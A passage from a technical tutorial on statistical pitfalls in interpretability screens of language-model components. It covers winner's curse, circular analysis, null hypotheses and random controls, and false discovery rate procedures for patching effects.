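In the example with 1,000 heads, s is 0.1 and the cutoff is 0.2. A real head has a true effect of 0.2, so a = 0, φ(0) = 0.399 and half of such heads pass. Those that pass have an average measured effect of 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.399 / 0.5 = 0.28. For heads with no effect, a = 2, and the formula gives 0.24. The 47 heads on the shortlist therefore have an average measured effect of 0.26, while their average true effect is 0.11. The 25 real heads that fail have an average measured effect of 0.12, which underestimates their true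 effect of 0.2.

The researcher can't detect this problem from ordinary error bars. A 95% confidence interval here extends 0.196 on either side of the estimate. Every false lead on the shortlist has a measured effect of at least 0.2, so none of their intervals includes the true value of 0. Across the whole shortlist, only about half of the 95% intervals contain the true effect.

Many screens keep components with large effects in either direction. With cutoffs at 0.2 and −0.2, about 43 heads with no effect would pass instead of 22. Their errors would cancel in a signed average, but a researcher who averaged the absolute values would still report an effect of 0.24.

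### Stricter cutoffs

Raising the cutoff removes false leads, but it also makes the estimates for the real heads that still pass less accurate, as the same formula shows.

| Cutoff | Real heads that pass | Their average measured effect | False leads that pass | Whole shortlist, measured | Whole shortlist, true |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 42 | 0.23 | 151 | 0.17 | 0.04 |
| 0.2 | 25 | 0.28 | 22 | 0.26 | 0.11 |
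| 0.3 | 8 | 0.35 | 1.3 | 0.35 | 0.17 |
| 0.4 | 1.1 | 0.44 | 0.03 | 0.44 | 0.19 |

At a cutoff of 0.4, a real head can pass only if its estimate is at least twice its true effect. Across the shortlist as a whole, however, raising the cutoff from 0.1 to 0.3 reduces the ratio of average measured effect to average true effect from about four to two, because most of the false leads drop out.

The amount of exaggeration depends on power, the probability that a real effect passes the cutoff. In genetic studies, the bias is greatest when power is low and the cutoff is extreme, according to *Estimating the Total Number of Susceptibility Variants Underlying Complex Diseases*. *Winner's curse in rare variant analysis* adds that estimates from the discovery sample tend to be too large unless power is 100%. At nearly full power, the bias is tiny. For example, a head with a true effect of 0.5 would pass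 a cutoff of 0.2 in 99.9% of studies, and selection would exaggerate its effect by less than 0.001.

A high score doesn't identify such a head. The highest scorer among the 50 real heads would have a measured effect of about 0.42 on average, although its true effect is 0.2, like all the others. Forde and colleagues distinguish this ranking bias, which comes from comparing many candidates, from the selection bias that a fixed threshold causes. Keeping the top ten components also causes selection bias, even without a fixed threshold, because the eleventh-highest score serves as the cutoff.

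### Failed replications in genetics

Göring and colleagues raised the problem for genome scans in 2001. According to Forde and colleagues, Göring's team found attempts to correct the bias unsatisfactory and concluded that only an independent sample could give accurate effect sizes. Geneticists have since developed better corrections.

Forde and colleagues also measured the bias directly. For each of three traits, they took two sets of results from UK Biobank, a large British health database, and used each set in turn for discovery and the other for replication. Without selection, about half of the replication estimates should be smaller than the discovery estimates. Among variants that passed the usual significance threshold of 0.00000005, the shares for the two discovery sets were 71% and 80% for body mass index, and 64% and 68% for height. At a looser threshold of 0.0005, the share rose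 to about 84% for body mass index and 70% for height. That fits the pattern in the table, where a loose cutoff admits many candidates with little or no true effect.

For type 2 diabetes, the results at the strict threshold were erratic, with 6% of the replication estimates smaller than the originals in one direction of replication and 100% in the other. Only 31 and 76 variants had passed the threshold, and many were close together on the genome and tend to be inherited together. They represented very few independent signals, so their errors were correlated. Network components that respond to the same prompts can also share errors, so ten shortlisted features may provide fewer than ten independent pieces of evidence.

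Exaggerated effects also lead researchers to plan follow-up studies that are too small. Suppose a researcher assumes the measured effect of 0.28 is accurate and wants an 80% chance of confirming the head with a one-sided test at the 5% level. The standard calculation gives 79 prompt pairs. But if the true effect is 0.2, the researcher needs 155 pairs, and a test on 79 succeeds only 55% of the time. Many heads with real effects would then fail to replicate.

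Palmer and Pe'er (2017), in *Statistical correction of the Winner's Curse explains replication variability*, tested how much of the replication failure in genetics the winner's curse could account for. Of 332 papers on measurable traits such as height, only 100 gave enough information. Those papers had tried to replicate findings in 1,652 independent regions of the genome. If the published effects had been accurate, 1,498 regions should have passed a 5% significance test in the replication data, but only 793 of the 1,652 (48%) did. Correcting for the winner's curse lowered the prediction to 888.

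The remaining gap of 95 had other causes. Some papers tested for replication in people whose continental ancestry differed from that of the original sample. Others reported only the maximum size of the replication sample, although data for many variants were missing for some participants. In the 39 papers with neither problem, Palmer and Pe'er predicted 458 replications and observed 457. When they used the maximum sample sizes for those papers instead of the correct ones, the prediction no longer fitted, which supports their explanation.

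A later analysis of the same 100 papers, *Accurate modeling of replication rates in genome-wide association studies* (Zou, Zhou and colleagues, 2022), attributes less of the replication failure to the winner's curse. Zou and colleagues counted 726 replications, requiring an effect in the same direction. Their model of the winner's curse predicted 973, but the prediction fell to 762 when they allowed for other differences between each discovery study and its replication. They estimated those differences from the replication results, so the fit was bound to improve somewhat. But their simulations also suggest that the correction Palmer and Pe'er used predicts too few replications when true effects are large, which would make the match between 457 and 458 partly luck.

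In both analyses, published effects made replication look far more likely than it was, but the analyses differ on how much of the shortfall came from chance and how much from real differences between studies. Interpretability researchers can separate these causes more easily. New prompts from the same template come from the same population, so an average fall in effect size on them points to the winner's curse. On a new kind of prompt, the component's true effect may also differ.

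### Circular analysis in neuroscience

Brain-imaging researchers have met a similar problem. A scanner records activity in around 100,000 small cubes of tissue, called voxels. A typical study selects the voxels that respond to some condition, then analyses them in detail. In *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience*, Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues (2009) call it "double dipping" when a study uses the same data for both steps and the selection can influence the result. They checked all 134 functional brain-imaging papers that five leading journals published in 2008 and found at least one such analysis in 57 of them (42%). They could not tell in another 20. They did not conclude that the main claims of those papers were wrong, because the distorted result was not always central and the distortion may have been small.

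The exaggeration can be very large. In one demonstration, volunteers looked at pictures of objects and judged either whether each object was animate or whether it was pleasant. The researchers used all the data to select voxels whose activity differed between any two conditions. They split the data in two only after this selection, then trained a classifier on one half and tested it on the other. The classifier identified which judgement the volunteer was making with over 90% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing.

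They repeated the analysis on random numbers and got equally good results. When they selected voxels without using the test half of the data, accuracy on the random numbers fell to chance. On the real data, the classifier could no longer tell which judgement the volunteer was making, so that original finding was an artefact. It still recognised the category of object with about 75% accuracy, so that finding was real, though the original analysis had exaggerated it.

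The study had separate training and test data, but the researchers had already used both to choose the voxels. Interpretability researchers make the same mistake if they pick features using all their prompts, then train a probe on half of them and test it on the other half.

Selection can also distort a comparison that wasn't used to make the selection. Kriegeskorte and colleagues simulated a brain region that was equally active in conditions A and B and inactive in C and D. They selected voxels that were more active in A than in D, correcting properly for the number of tests, and then used the same data to test whether the region responded more to A than to B. This test had a nominal false-positive rate of 5%, but it gave a false positive in 20 of 100 simulations, because voxels whose noise happened to raise their measured activity in A were more likely to be selected.

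Suppose a researcher picks attention heads that matter more for questions about cities than for arithmetic. If the researcher then reuses the same city prompts to compare cities with rivers, those heads will tend to look more important for cities, even if they contribute equally to both.

### How much component scores vary

The noisier the scores are, the more serious this problem is for interpretability. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured the noise for edges in GPT-2 small, on the name task and on a task where the model must complete a year with a later one. When they patched every edge exactly on each prompt, the standard deviation of an edge's effect across prompts was typically about half its mean. With attribution patching, it was often larger than the mean.

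They conclude that picking stable circuits from a limited set of prompts is precarious. That is true for a handful of prompts, but averaging over many prompts can give a precise estimate even when the scores vary widely. If the standard deviation is half the mean, an average over 100 independent prompts has a standard error of 5% of the mean. For an edge whose true effect is exactly at the cutoff, the formula gives an exaggeration of 4%. With 10 prompts it would be 13%, and with a single prompt 40%. For attribution-patching scores whose standard deviation equals their mean, these exaggerations would double.

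These exact edge scores vary far less relative to their mean than those of the invented heads, whose standard deviation is five times the mean effect. But this ratio varies across components. It can be very high for a component that pushes the output in different directions on different prompts, and it has no finite value for a component whose mean effect is zero.

Méloux and colleagues also tested how much the choice of prompts affects which edges end up in a circuit. They used the bootstrap, which imitates collecting new data by drawing prompts at random from the original set. Each new set is as large as the original, but some prompts appear several times and others not at all. They ran the whole procedure on 100 such sets, using a refined form of attribution patching. They measured the overlap between two circuits as the number of shared edges divided by the number of edges that appear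 in either. The overlap averaged 0.56 across models and tasks, which means about 14 shared edges for two circuits of 20 edges each.

The overlap varied widely across models and tasks. It was 0.67 for GPT-2 small on the name task, but 0.39 for Llama-3.2-1B on the same task. It was 1.00 for GPT-2 small on verb agreement, where almost every version of the method returned a circuit of one edge. Without that case, the average overlap would be 0.50. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable if its average overlap exceeds 0.8.

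With entirely new prompts from the same generators, the average overlap was 0.79. Méloux and colleagues take this to mean that the general mechanism is fairly robust even though individual edges fluctuate. But new prompts also add sampling noise, and the bootstrap should add about the same amount if the sets are equal in size. The difference between 0.56 and 0.79 suggests that the two kinds of data differed in some other way, perhaps in size, so the bootstrap figure of 0.56 may underestimate the overlap for new prompts.

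In a further experiment on GPT-2 small, the researchers varied the analysis settings as well as the prompts and produced 330 circuits. Of 32,491 possible edges, 464 appeared in at least one circuit and only 7 appeared in more than 80% of them. Edges that appear only with some prompts probably have scores near the cutoff, and the winner's curse affects those edges most. The overlaps between circuits show which edges get chosen, but they do not measure how far those edges' scores would fall on new prompts.

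### Exact patching on the same prompts

Kramár and colleagues consider false positives a minor problem, because exact patching of the top-ranked nodes reveals them. This is right for the effects they wanted to measure. Many of their experiments concern a single prompt pair, and exact patching gives the effect on that pair without error. Another covers all 120 prompt pairs that a set of six names allows. But a researcher who tests 100 prompt pairs usually wants to say something about a larger population of prompts, and then a score from attribution patching has two errors:

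score = true mean effect + sampling error + approximation error.

Exact patching on the same 100 pairs removes the approximation error but leaves the sampling error unchanged. In the original example, the scores were already exact, so patching the shortlist again on the same prompts would return the same numbers, and all 22 false leads would pass.

For a more realistic case, suppose the researcher screens the same heads with attribution patching, and the approximation errors also follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.1, unrelated to the sampling errors. At a cutoff of 0.2, the shortlist now contains 75 heads with no effect and 25 real ones. Their average effects would be:

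| Heads on the shortlist | Screening score | Exact patching, same prompts | Exact patching, fresh prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75 with no effect | 0.26 | 0.13 | 0.00 |
| 25 with a true effect of 0.2 | 0.31 | 0.26 | 0.20 |

The exact patching in the middle column is worth doing, but it is easy to mistake for a thorough check because the effects shrink and many heads drop out. Discarding every head whose exact effect is below 0.2 cuts the share of false leads from 75% to 42%, leaving 14 false leads and 19 real heads. But on 100 fresh prompt pairs, fewer than one of those 14 false leads would be expected to reach 0.2 again.

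### When more prompts are enough

Researchers can often use enough prompts to make sampling noise negligible. With 10,000 independent prompt pairs, the standard error is 0.01 and a cutoff of 0.1 lies ten standard errors from both groups of heads in the example. The screen would almost certainly pick exactly the 50 heads with real effects, with no noticeable exaggeration. Exact patching of 1,000 heads on 10,000 pairs takes 10 million runs of the model, which is less than three hours at 1,000 runs a second, the rate Kramár and colleagues used in their compute estimate.

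A larger screen needs a wider margin between the cutoff and zero. With 950 ineffective heads, a cutoff three standard errors above zero lets about one through. With 2.1 million ineffective features, as many as OpenAI screened in its search for the "toxic persona", the same cutoff would let through about 2,800. Raising the cutoff to five standard errors brings the expected number below one. To do this while keeping the cutoff at the same effect size, the researcher needs only 2.8 times as many prompts. This assumes that the bell curve is still accurate that far from zero, which it may not be if a few prompts have enormous effects.

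Avoiding exaggeration also requires the effects of interest to lie well above the cutoff. In Forde and colleagues' simulations, increasing the sample from 30,000 to 300,000 people reduced the share of badly overestimated variants. But a larger sample also lets researchers look for weaker effects, and those near the new detection limit will again be exaggerated.

Additional prompts are sometimes hard to obtain, because a study may depend on a fixed benchmark, on labels from human experts, or on a rare failure that researchers have observed only a few dozen times. Measuring billions of neuron nodes exactly is also infeasible, however many prompts there are.

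Nor do 10,000 prompts count as 10,000 independent observations if a program made them from a few templates. Suppose there are k templates with m prompts each. Let τ be the standard deviation of a head's mean effect from one template to another, and σ the standard deviation among prompts within a template. The standard error of the overall average is then

√(τ²/k + σ²/(km)).

Suppose a study uses 10 templates with 1,000 prompts each, and the variance is 0.09 between templates (τ²) and 0.91 within them (σ²), for a total of 1, as in the original example. The standard error is 0.095, only slightly below the 0.1 that 100 independent prompts would give. Adding more names and cities to the same ten templates could not bring it below 0.095. The standard error for a claim about those ten templates alone would be about 0.01, but reducing it for a claim about a wider range of sentences requires writing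 more templates.

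## Deciding what would count as a false lead

In the example of 1,000 heads, 22 heads on the shortlist are false leads because their true mean effect is exactly 0. If the 950 weak heads instead had a mean effect of 0.02, a tenth of the effect of the other 50, about 34 of them would reach the cutoff of 0.2. The shortlist would contain no false leads if the term means a head with no effect, but 34 if it means a head with an effect below 0.1. More data can't settle which count is right, because that depends on the choice of null hypothesis.

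Researchers have four main options:

| Null hypothesis | Claim that rejecting it supports | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The mean effect is zero | The component has some average effect | With enough prompts, almost any head qualifies |
| The mean effect is no larger than a stated minimum | The effect is big enough to matter | Researchers have to choose the minimum and defend it |
| The effect is no larger than that of a matched random component | The component matters more than others like it | The result depends on what the researchers match |
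| The result is no stronger than the same analysis gives in a randomised network | The result depends on what the network learned | Too easy to reject for some measures |

### Testing against a minimum effect

An attention head adds something to the running vector on every prompt, and later layers respond to it, so its mean effect is very unlikely to be exactly 0. A test against zero would usually miss a head with an effect of 0.02 if it used 100 prompt pairs, but would detect it 64% of the time with 10,000 pairs and almost always with 100,000. Collecting more data therefore leads researchers to report more heads that hardly matter.

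Sparse autoencoder features are a partial exception, because ablating a feature that is inactive on a prompt changes nothing. In models trained on artificial languages, *Analyzing (In)Abilities of SAEs via Formal Languages* (2024) found that most features had no causal effect. The problem with zero remains for active features.

To test against a minimum effect m, subtract it from the estimate X before dividing by the standard error s:

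z = (X − m) / s.

The p-value is 1 − Φ(z), the probability that a head with a true effect of exactly m would score at least X. Heads with smaller effects are even less likely to score that high. If m = 0.1 and s = 0.1, a head that scores 0.2 has a p-value of 16%, compared with 2.3% in a test against zero. A head needs a score of 0.264 for a p-value of 5%. About 13 of the 50 real heads and 4 of the 950 heads with no effect would reach that score.

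To have an 80% chance of confirming this stricter claim for a head with a true effect of 0.2, a study needs 619 prompt pairs, four times as many as the 155 needed for a test against zero. Testing against zero and then discarding every head with an estimate below 0.1 would require less data. But with a large sample, a head whose true effect is just under 0.1 would pass almost half the time.

Researchers should choose the smallest effect worth explaining based on their claim, before they see the scores. If swapping the whole prompt changes the output measure by 4, a head with an effect of 0.1 moves it by 2.5% of that amount, and they can decide in advance whether that is enough. Sampling noise can't replace this decision because it depends on the number of prompts, which has no bearing on whether an effect is large enough to matter. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language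 Models* (2026) estimates how much two measurements of the same circuit can differ when only the sample of 200 test prompts changes. That estimate is a sensible floor for comparing circuits, but it would shrink about tenfold with 20,000 prompts.

Averages of absolute effects need a minimum too, because such an average is zero only if the feature never changes the output. Researchers may prefer this measure for features whose effects change direction between contexts. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, removed the same features in many contexts and found that few pushed the output in one consistent direction.

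### Matched random components

Instead of choosing a minimum, researchers can compare a component with others picked at random. This comparison is too easy to pass if the random components are inactive. In a test with known features, *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) matched each known feature to the most similar feature in a deliberately degraded autoencoder. In 17 of 22 cases, ablating the match had no effect because the match was never active when the known feature was present.

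Nourbakhsh and colleagues avoided this problem in their audit of features that predict errors. They drew their random features only from those active on the test questions and tested each on up to ten questions where it was most active, as they did with the selected features. This control is much harder to beat, which helps explain why the selected features moved the answer gap only slightly more than the random ones.

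Whether a top-scoring feature counts as a false lead can depend on the choice of control. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Logprob Without Causal Verification*, tried to stop three language models from revealing memorised personal data, such as names and phone numbers. For each of 36 combinations of model, layer and type of data, they picked the autoencoder feature whose suppression most reduced the log-probability of the memorised text. They then tested it on separate examples against two controls. Both controls changed the activations by the same amount as suppressing the feature did, one in a random direction and the other in the direction of another feature from the same autoencoder.

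In 17 of the 36 combinations, suppressing the feature lowered the average log-probability by at least 0.3, which looks like success. Lee and colleagues then also required the memorised text to fall in the model's ranking of possible outputs, and both effects to be at least five times as large as those of random directions. Only one combination passed, or three when the required ratio was lowered to two.

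For names in layer 8 of the Llama model, the selected feature had a much larger effect than random directions, but 14 of 20 other features' directions had larger effects than the selected feature. A random direction in a space with thousands of dimensions is nearly perpendicular to the directions that the model uses, so it is a weak control. In the one successful combination, names in layer 16 of the same model, none of the 20 other features' directions had an effect close to the selected feature's. That feature's effect was about 2,000 times that of a random direction, but this ratio is hard to interpret because the random effect was close to zero.

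Researchers usually need a control that matches the component's layer, how often it is active, and the size of the intervention. Each match narrows the claim. For example, a feature may matter mainly because it is active so often, and comparing it with an equally active control leaves out that part of its importance.

### The best of many

Comparing the winner of a search with random components on the same data is misleading, even if the components are well matched. If none of the 1,000 heads has any effect and their scores are independent and normally distributed, the probability that all of them score below z standard errors is Φ(z)¹⁰⁰⁰. The median and mean of the highest score are then both about 3.2 standard errors. With a standard error of 0.1, the top head would typically score 0.32, well above the cutoff of 0.2.

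A researcher might compare that head with 50 others drawn at random. Their scores average about 0 with a standard deviation of 0.1, so it looks like an outlier of more than three standard deviations. It also scores higher than all 50, but the comparison was certain to succeed before anyone collected the data, because the head was chosen as the highest scorer of 1,000.

A fair comparison is with the winners of the same search on data that contain no effect. The bar rises with the number of components:

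| Components, none with an effect | Typical highest score, in standard errors | Highest score exceeded in 5% of screens |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2.2 | 3.1 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 3.9 |
| 8,192 | 3.8 | 4.4 |
| 2.1 million | 5.0 | 5.5 |

In the original example, where 50 heads have a real effect of 0.2, a head must score at least 0.39 to pass the best-of-many test at the 5% level. At least one of these 50 would pass in 78% of studies, but on average only 1.5 would. The test suits a claim about the top head but is very strict for a whole shortlist. For a shortlist, researchers can use procedures that allow a known share of false leads.

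Real scores are correlated and may not follow a bell curve, so it is safer to build the null distribution from the data. For signed patching effects, a researcher can flip a coin for each prompt pair to decide whether to reverse the sign of all 1,000 effects on that pair. Reversing them together preserves the correlations between heads. The researcher then recomputes each head's average and records the highest, running the whole procedure, including the coin flips, 999 times. If k of those maxima are at least as high as the real one, the p-value is (k + 1)/1,000. This assumes that an irrelevant head's effects are symmetric around zero. To test against a minimum effect, the researcher first subtracts that minimum from every effect. For features chosen because they distinguish two groups of prompts, the researcher can shuffle the group labels and run the whole selection again.

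In *How Safety Training Suppresses Cultural Knowledge in LLMs*, Zahraei, Tur and colleagues (2026) trained a sparse autoencoder with 8,192 features on the model Tulu-3-8B and looked for a feature that marks survey questions on sensitive topics. They chose the one with the highest F1, a score that is high only if the feature is active on many sensitive questions and few others. They then set it to zero, measured the change in the model's internal prediction, and compared that change with the effects of 50 random features. It was an outlier of 36.9 standard deviations.

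The comparison is less circular than the one with the top head, because Zahraei and colleagues selected the feature for its F1 and not for its ablation effect. It shows that the editing procedure alone does not move the output, and that this feature has an effect on sensitive questions that a typical feature lacks. But the autoencoder allows only 32 active features at a time, so an average feature is active on 0.4% of inputs, and there was little to remove for most of the 50. The search favoured features that are active on the same questions used to measure the effect. The figure of 36.9 is therefore weak evidence of how unusual the feature is among active ones. Zahraei and colleagues say that the control establishes specificity but not the size of the effect, since it used a different training run and output measure from their main result.

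They also repeated the search in 30 separately trained autoencoders. The highest F1 in each search was between 0.39 and 0.46, and ablating the winning feature raised the predicted answer in 16 of the 30. Chance could also produce such a narrow range of F1, because the best of many chance scores is fairly stable and all 30 searches used the same questions. Better evidence against chance comes from two other model families, where the features had an F1 of only about 0.07. Shuffling the question labels and repeating the search would test directly whether chance could produce 0.41. Running the same search for other topics and ablating the winning features would test whether the ablation effect is special.

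### Random dictionaries

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) uses the same tests to compare the top scorers from ordinary autoencoders with the top scorers from partly random ones. In one version, the feature directions stay at their random starting values throughout training. In a second, they can move only slightly. In a third, the weights that determine which inputs activate each feature stay random. Training adjusts the rest of the autoencoder, and the language model is an ordinary trained one.

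One test searches the whole dictionary, which had 73,728 features for Gemma-2-2B, for the feature that best separates examples of a concept from other text, then trains a probe on it. The best features of a fully trained autoencoder gave an average accuracy of 0.72, compared with 0.69 for an autoencoder with fixed random directions and 0.50 for guessing. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that in a dictionary this large, some features will match a concept by chance. An accuracy of 0.72 for a top feature is therefore weak evidence that training discovered the concept.

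The random versions also scored close to the trained ones on other tests. Automatically written descriptions predicted when a feature was active with an accuracy of 0.87 for random features and 0.90 for trained features. On a test of changing one fact while leaving others alone, the random versions scored 0.73 and the trained version 0.72.

These headline figures make the baselines look slightly better than they are, because each uses whichever random version did best on that test. The version with fixed directions did well on probing but scored only about 0.55 on editing facts. Across all models and versions, trained autoencoders were significantly better in 21 of 30 probing comparisons and 20 of 30 editing comparisons. With only three training runs per version, the remaining comparisons do not establish that random and trained autoencoders are equally good.

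When a random baseline matches a trained autoencoder, researchers should suspect the score as well as the features. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, scored the same autoencoder repeatedly and estimated that two single scores on this probing test must differ by about 0.035 to be reliably different. The gap between 0.72 and 0.69 is smaller, but Korznikov and colleagues averaged over three runs, which reduces the difference needed. A version of the test with 113 datasets instead of 5 can detect differences of 0.004. Chanin also found that two other standard scores can fall as an autoencoder trains, which makes an untrained one look better.

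### Randomised networks

A more drastic null replaces the language model's weights with random ones. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* reports chance correlations in a random BERT network, which a correction for the number of tests should remove. It also reports that a probe on the same network's activations predicted the sentiment of film reviews better than guessing. A correction can't remove this second result, because the probe really does predict sentiment. Reviews contain words that reveal the writer's opinion, and random layers preserve some information about those words. The probe's success is therefore not evidence that the network learned to compute sentiment.

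To catch this mistake, the paper repeats the analysis on 100 networks with fresh random weights and counts how many score at least as high as the trained one. If k do, the p-value is (k + 1)/101. Probes for sentiment did much better than guessing at every layer of trained BERT, but they were not statistically distinguishable from probes on the random networks at any layer. Probes for parts of speech did significantly better on the trained network than on the random ones only at the middle layers. The other layers may still contain that information, but the test gives no evidence that training added it.

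A third experiment predicted the coordinates of places from their names in Pythia-160M. The random networks kept the trained embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens at the input. The embeddings alone gave an R² of about 0.45, and passing them through random layers lowered it to about 0.38. The trained layers raised it slightly, and by the final layer it was clearly higher than in the random networks. Keeping the trained embeddings restricts the comparison to what the layers contribute, and re-initialising only one block would restrict it to what that block contributes.

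A randomised network may be too weak a baseline for patching. It can't predict which country Barcelona is in, so replacing one of its heads may barely affect the probability of "Spain". Almost any head in the trained network would then score above this baseline.

None of these nulls helps when several explanations fit equally well. The paper gives the example of two components, A and B, that both copy the input, and an output that is 1 if either component is 1. A alone explains the behaviour perfectly, as does B. Ablating only one leaves the output unchanged, so a test of single effects would rule out both. Separating the explanations requires further interventions, such as setting A to 1 when the input is 0.

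### Tests for whole circuits

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, applied formal tests to six published circuits. The first test's null hypothesis is that the circuit and the full model are about equally likely to outperform each other on a random prompt, within a stated tolerance. The second's is that removing the circuit leaves a network whose performance is unrelated to the full model's. The third test checks for unnecessary connections. It adds random paths to the circuit, measures the effect of removing one of the added edges, and compares the effects of removing the circuit's own edges with that baseline.

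Two circuits built into models by hand passed all three tests. Of the four discovered in trained models, the induction circuit passed the second and third tests, a circuit for completing Python documentation passed only the third, and the other two passed none. A circuit passes either of the first two tests if the null is not rejected, so a small sample makes passing easier. Positive evidence that a circuit is equivalent to the model requires rejecting the opposite null, that the two differ by more than the tolerance.

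Shi and colleagues also proposed an easier test, which compares a circuit with random circuits. Later work suggests that this test can be very easy to pass. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), all 75 circuits did better than every one of 100 random edge sets of the same size, but only the circuits had been found by a search algorithm. A stricter null would repeat the whole search on prompts with shuffled labels.

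Random sets are a fairer control when the test prompts were not used in the search, because noise in those prompts cannot have influenced which components were chosen. In *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026) selected eight heads in Pythia-410M using only strings of symbols. They then ablated those heads while the model judged which of two claims had more written reports supporting it. Accuracy fell by 8.2 percentage points, compared with 0.8 for random sets of eight heads from the same layers.

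## Choosing a shortlist with a known rate of false leads

Once researchers have a null hypothesis, they can compute a p-value for every component, but they must then decide how small a p-value has to be for a component to make the shortlist. One common standard limits the family-wise error rate, the probability that the shortlist contains even one false lead. The simplest way to do this is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the acceptable probability by the number of tests. The genome-wide threshold of 0.00000005 comes from this calculation. For 1,000 heads and a 5% error rate, a head needs a p-value of at most 0.00005. In the running example, that corresponds to a score of 0.39, the same threshold as in the best-of-many test.

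This strictness suits a claim that a single error would ruin. Benjamini and Hochberg (1995), in *Controlling the False Discovery Rate*, argued that a screen can tolerate some errors. Its purpose is to pass on as many good candidates as possible, and false leads do harm mainly when there are enough of them to burden the confirmatory work that follows. They proposed limiting the expected share of false leads instead. If a shortlist has R components and V of them are false leads, the false discovery rate is

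FDR = E[V / max(R, 1)],

where the average runs over imagined repetitions of the study, and an empty list counts as having no false leads.

### The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure

To aim for a false discovery rate of q among m components:

1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Give the k-th smallest a limit of qk/m.
3. Find the largest k whose p-value is within its limit.
4. Keep the k components with the smallest p-values. If no p-value is within its limit, keep none.

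Here are the seven highest scores from one imagined run with 1,000 heads and a 10% target:

| Rank | Score | p-value | Limit | Within limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.420 | 0.00001 | 0.0001 | Yes |
| 2 | 0.352 | 0.00022 | 0.0002 | No |
| 3 | 0.345 | 0.00028 | 0.0003 | Yes |
| 4 | 0.341 | 0.00033 | 0.0004 | Yes |
| 5 | 0.335 | 0.00040 | 0.0005 | Yes |
| 6 | 0.328 | 0.00052 | 0.0006 | Yes |
| 7 | 0.302 | 0.00126 | 0.0007 | No |

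If every later head also exceeds its limit, the shortlist has six heads. The second head stays on it, even though it exceeds its own limit, because the shortlist includes every head up to the last one that meets its limit.

The limits come from an estimate of the share of false leads. Suppose the researcher keeps every component with a p-value of at most t. A component without an effect passes with probability t, so the expected number of false leads is at most mt. Dividing by R(t), the number of components that passed, gives an estimated share of mt/R(t), and the procedure uses the loosest cutoff that keeps this estimate at or below q. For the earlier shortlist of 47 heads, with a cutoff of 2.3%, the estimate is 23/47, or about 49%. This is close to the true share of 47%, and the researcher can calculate it without knowing which heads are false leads.

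Benjamini and Hochberg illustrated their procedure's gain over Bonferroni with a clinical trial that compared two heart attack treatments on 15 outcomes. Bonferroni at 5% required a p-value of at most 0.0033 and kept three differences. Their procedure also kept a fourth, a reduction in deaths, because its p-value of 0.0095 was under the limit of 0.0133.

In the example with 1,000 heads, different standards would typically give these results:

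| Standard | Lowest score kept | Real heads | False leads | Average measured effect of the real heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Family-wise error 5% | 0.39 | 1.5 | 0.05 | 0.43 |
| False discovery rate 5% | 0.37 | 2.4 | 0.1 | 0.41 |
| False discovery rate 10% | 0.32 | 5.3 | 0.6 | 0.37 |
| False discovery rate 20% | 0.28 | 10.8 | 2.5 | 0.34 |
| False discovery rate 50% | 0.20 | 26 | 23 | 0.28 |

A false discovery target of 10% keeps about six heads, five of which have a real effect. The measured effects of those five average 0.37, although the true effect of each is 0.2. False discovery control affects which heads make the list but doesn't correct their measured effects. A stricter target makes the exaggeration worse, for the same reason that a higher cutoff did.

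A target of 20% or more false leads can be sensible when the next step takes little effort. But with 400 prompt pairs instead of 100, the researcher could keep the 10% target and get about 51 heads, 46 of them real. The real heads would have an average measured effect of 0.21.

### What the target promises

The target limits the average share of false leads over many studies. Benjamini and Hochberg explain that no procedure can limit the share in every single study, because if no component has an effect, any list that isn't empty consists entirely of false leads. In that situation, a 10% target means that at most 10% of studies report any components. A list of six heads can't contain exactly 10% false leads anyway, since one false lead is already 17% of the list.

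The target also applies to the list as a whole. In the example, a head that scores 0.42 has about a 3% chance of being a false lead, while one at the cutoff of 0.32 has about an 18% chance. If a researcher selects 13 heads at a 20% target and then writes up the three with the most appealing explanations, the 20% target does not apply to those three.

Studies of several layers or tasks can run the procedure separately on each. Benjamini and Yekutieli (2001) report in *The Control of the False Discovery Rate in Multiple Testing under Dependency* that this also controls the overall rate if each layer or task has many hypotheses and at least one false null hypothesis. This guarantee doesn't cover a researcher who tries 20 tasks and reports only the one that produced a list.

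### Getting p-values from patching effects

Suppose a component has effects d₁, …, dₙ on n independent prompt pairs. Let d̄ be their average and SD their standard deviation. The usual test statistic is

T = d̄ / (SD / √n).

Researchers can test against a minimum effect by subtracting it from d̄ first. The example used a bell curve for T because the standard deviation was known. In practice, researchers estimate it from the same effects and should use the t distribution, which has heavier tails. A score 3.24 standard errors above zero has a p-value of 0.0006 under the bell curve, 0.0008 under the t distribution with 100 pairs, and about 0.002 with 20 pairs. These small differences matter because the p-value limits are also small. When the prompts come from a few templates, the independent observations are the template averages, and n is the number of templates.

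The coin-flip test avoids assuming a bell curve. To get a p-value for each component, the researcher compares its real average with its own sign-flipped averages instead of with the highest average in each round. With B rounds of flips, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(B + 1). The first limit for 1,000 heads at a 10% target is 0.0001, which requires 9,999 rounds. Screening 2.1 million features would require about 21 million rounds. A long list of discoveries needs fewer, because the limits rise with rank. With only ten pairs of prompts, there are 1,024 possible patterns of signs, so no p-value can be much below 0.001 however many rounds the researcher runs.

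P-values should come from exact patching where possible. If attribution patching gives a head with no effect an average estimate of 0.05 over all possible pairs, then with 10,000 pairs that estimate lies five standard errors from zero. The procedure will declare a discovery because the average estimate is nonzero, even though the head does nothing. Exact patching of 1,000 heads on 100 pairs takes less than two minutes at 1,000 runs a second. In a larger screen, the researcher can patch only the top-ranked components exactly, give all the others a p-value of 1, and keep m at the full number screened.

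### Components that respond to the same prompts

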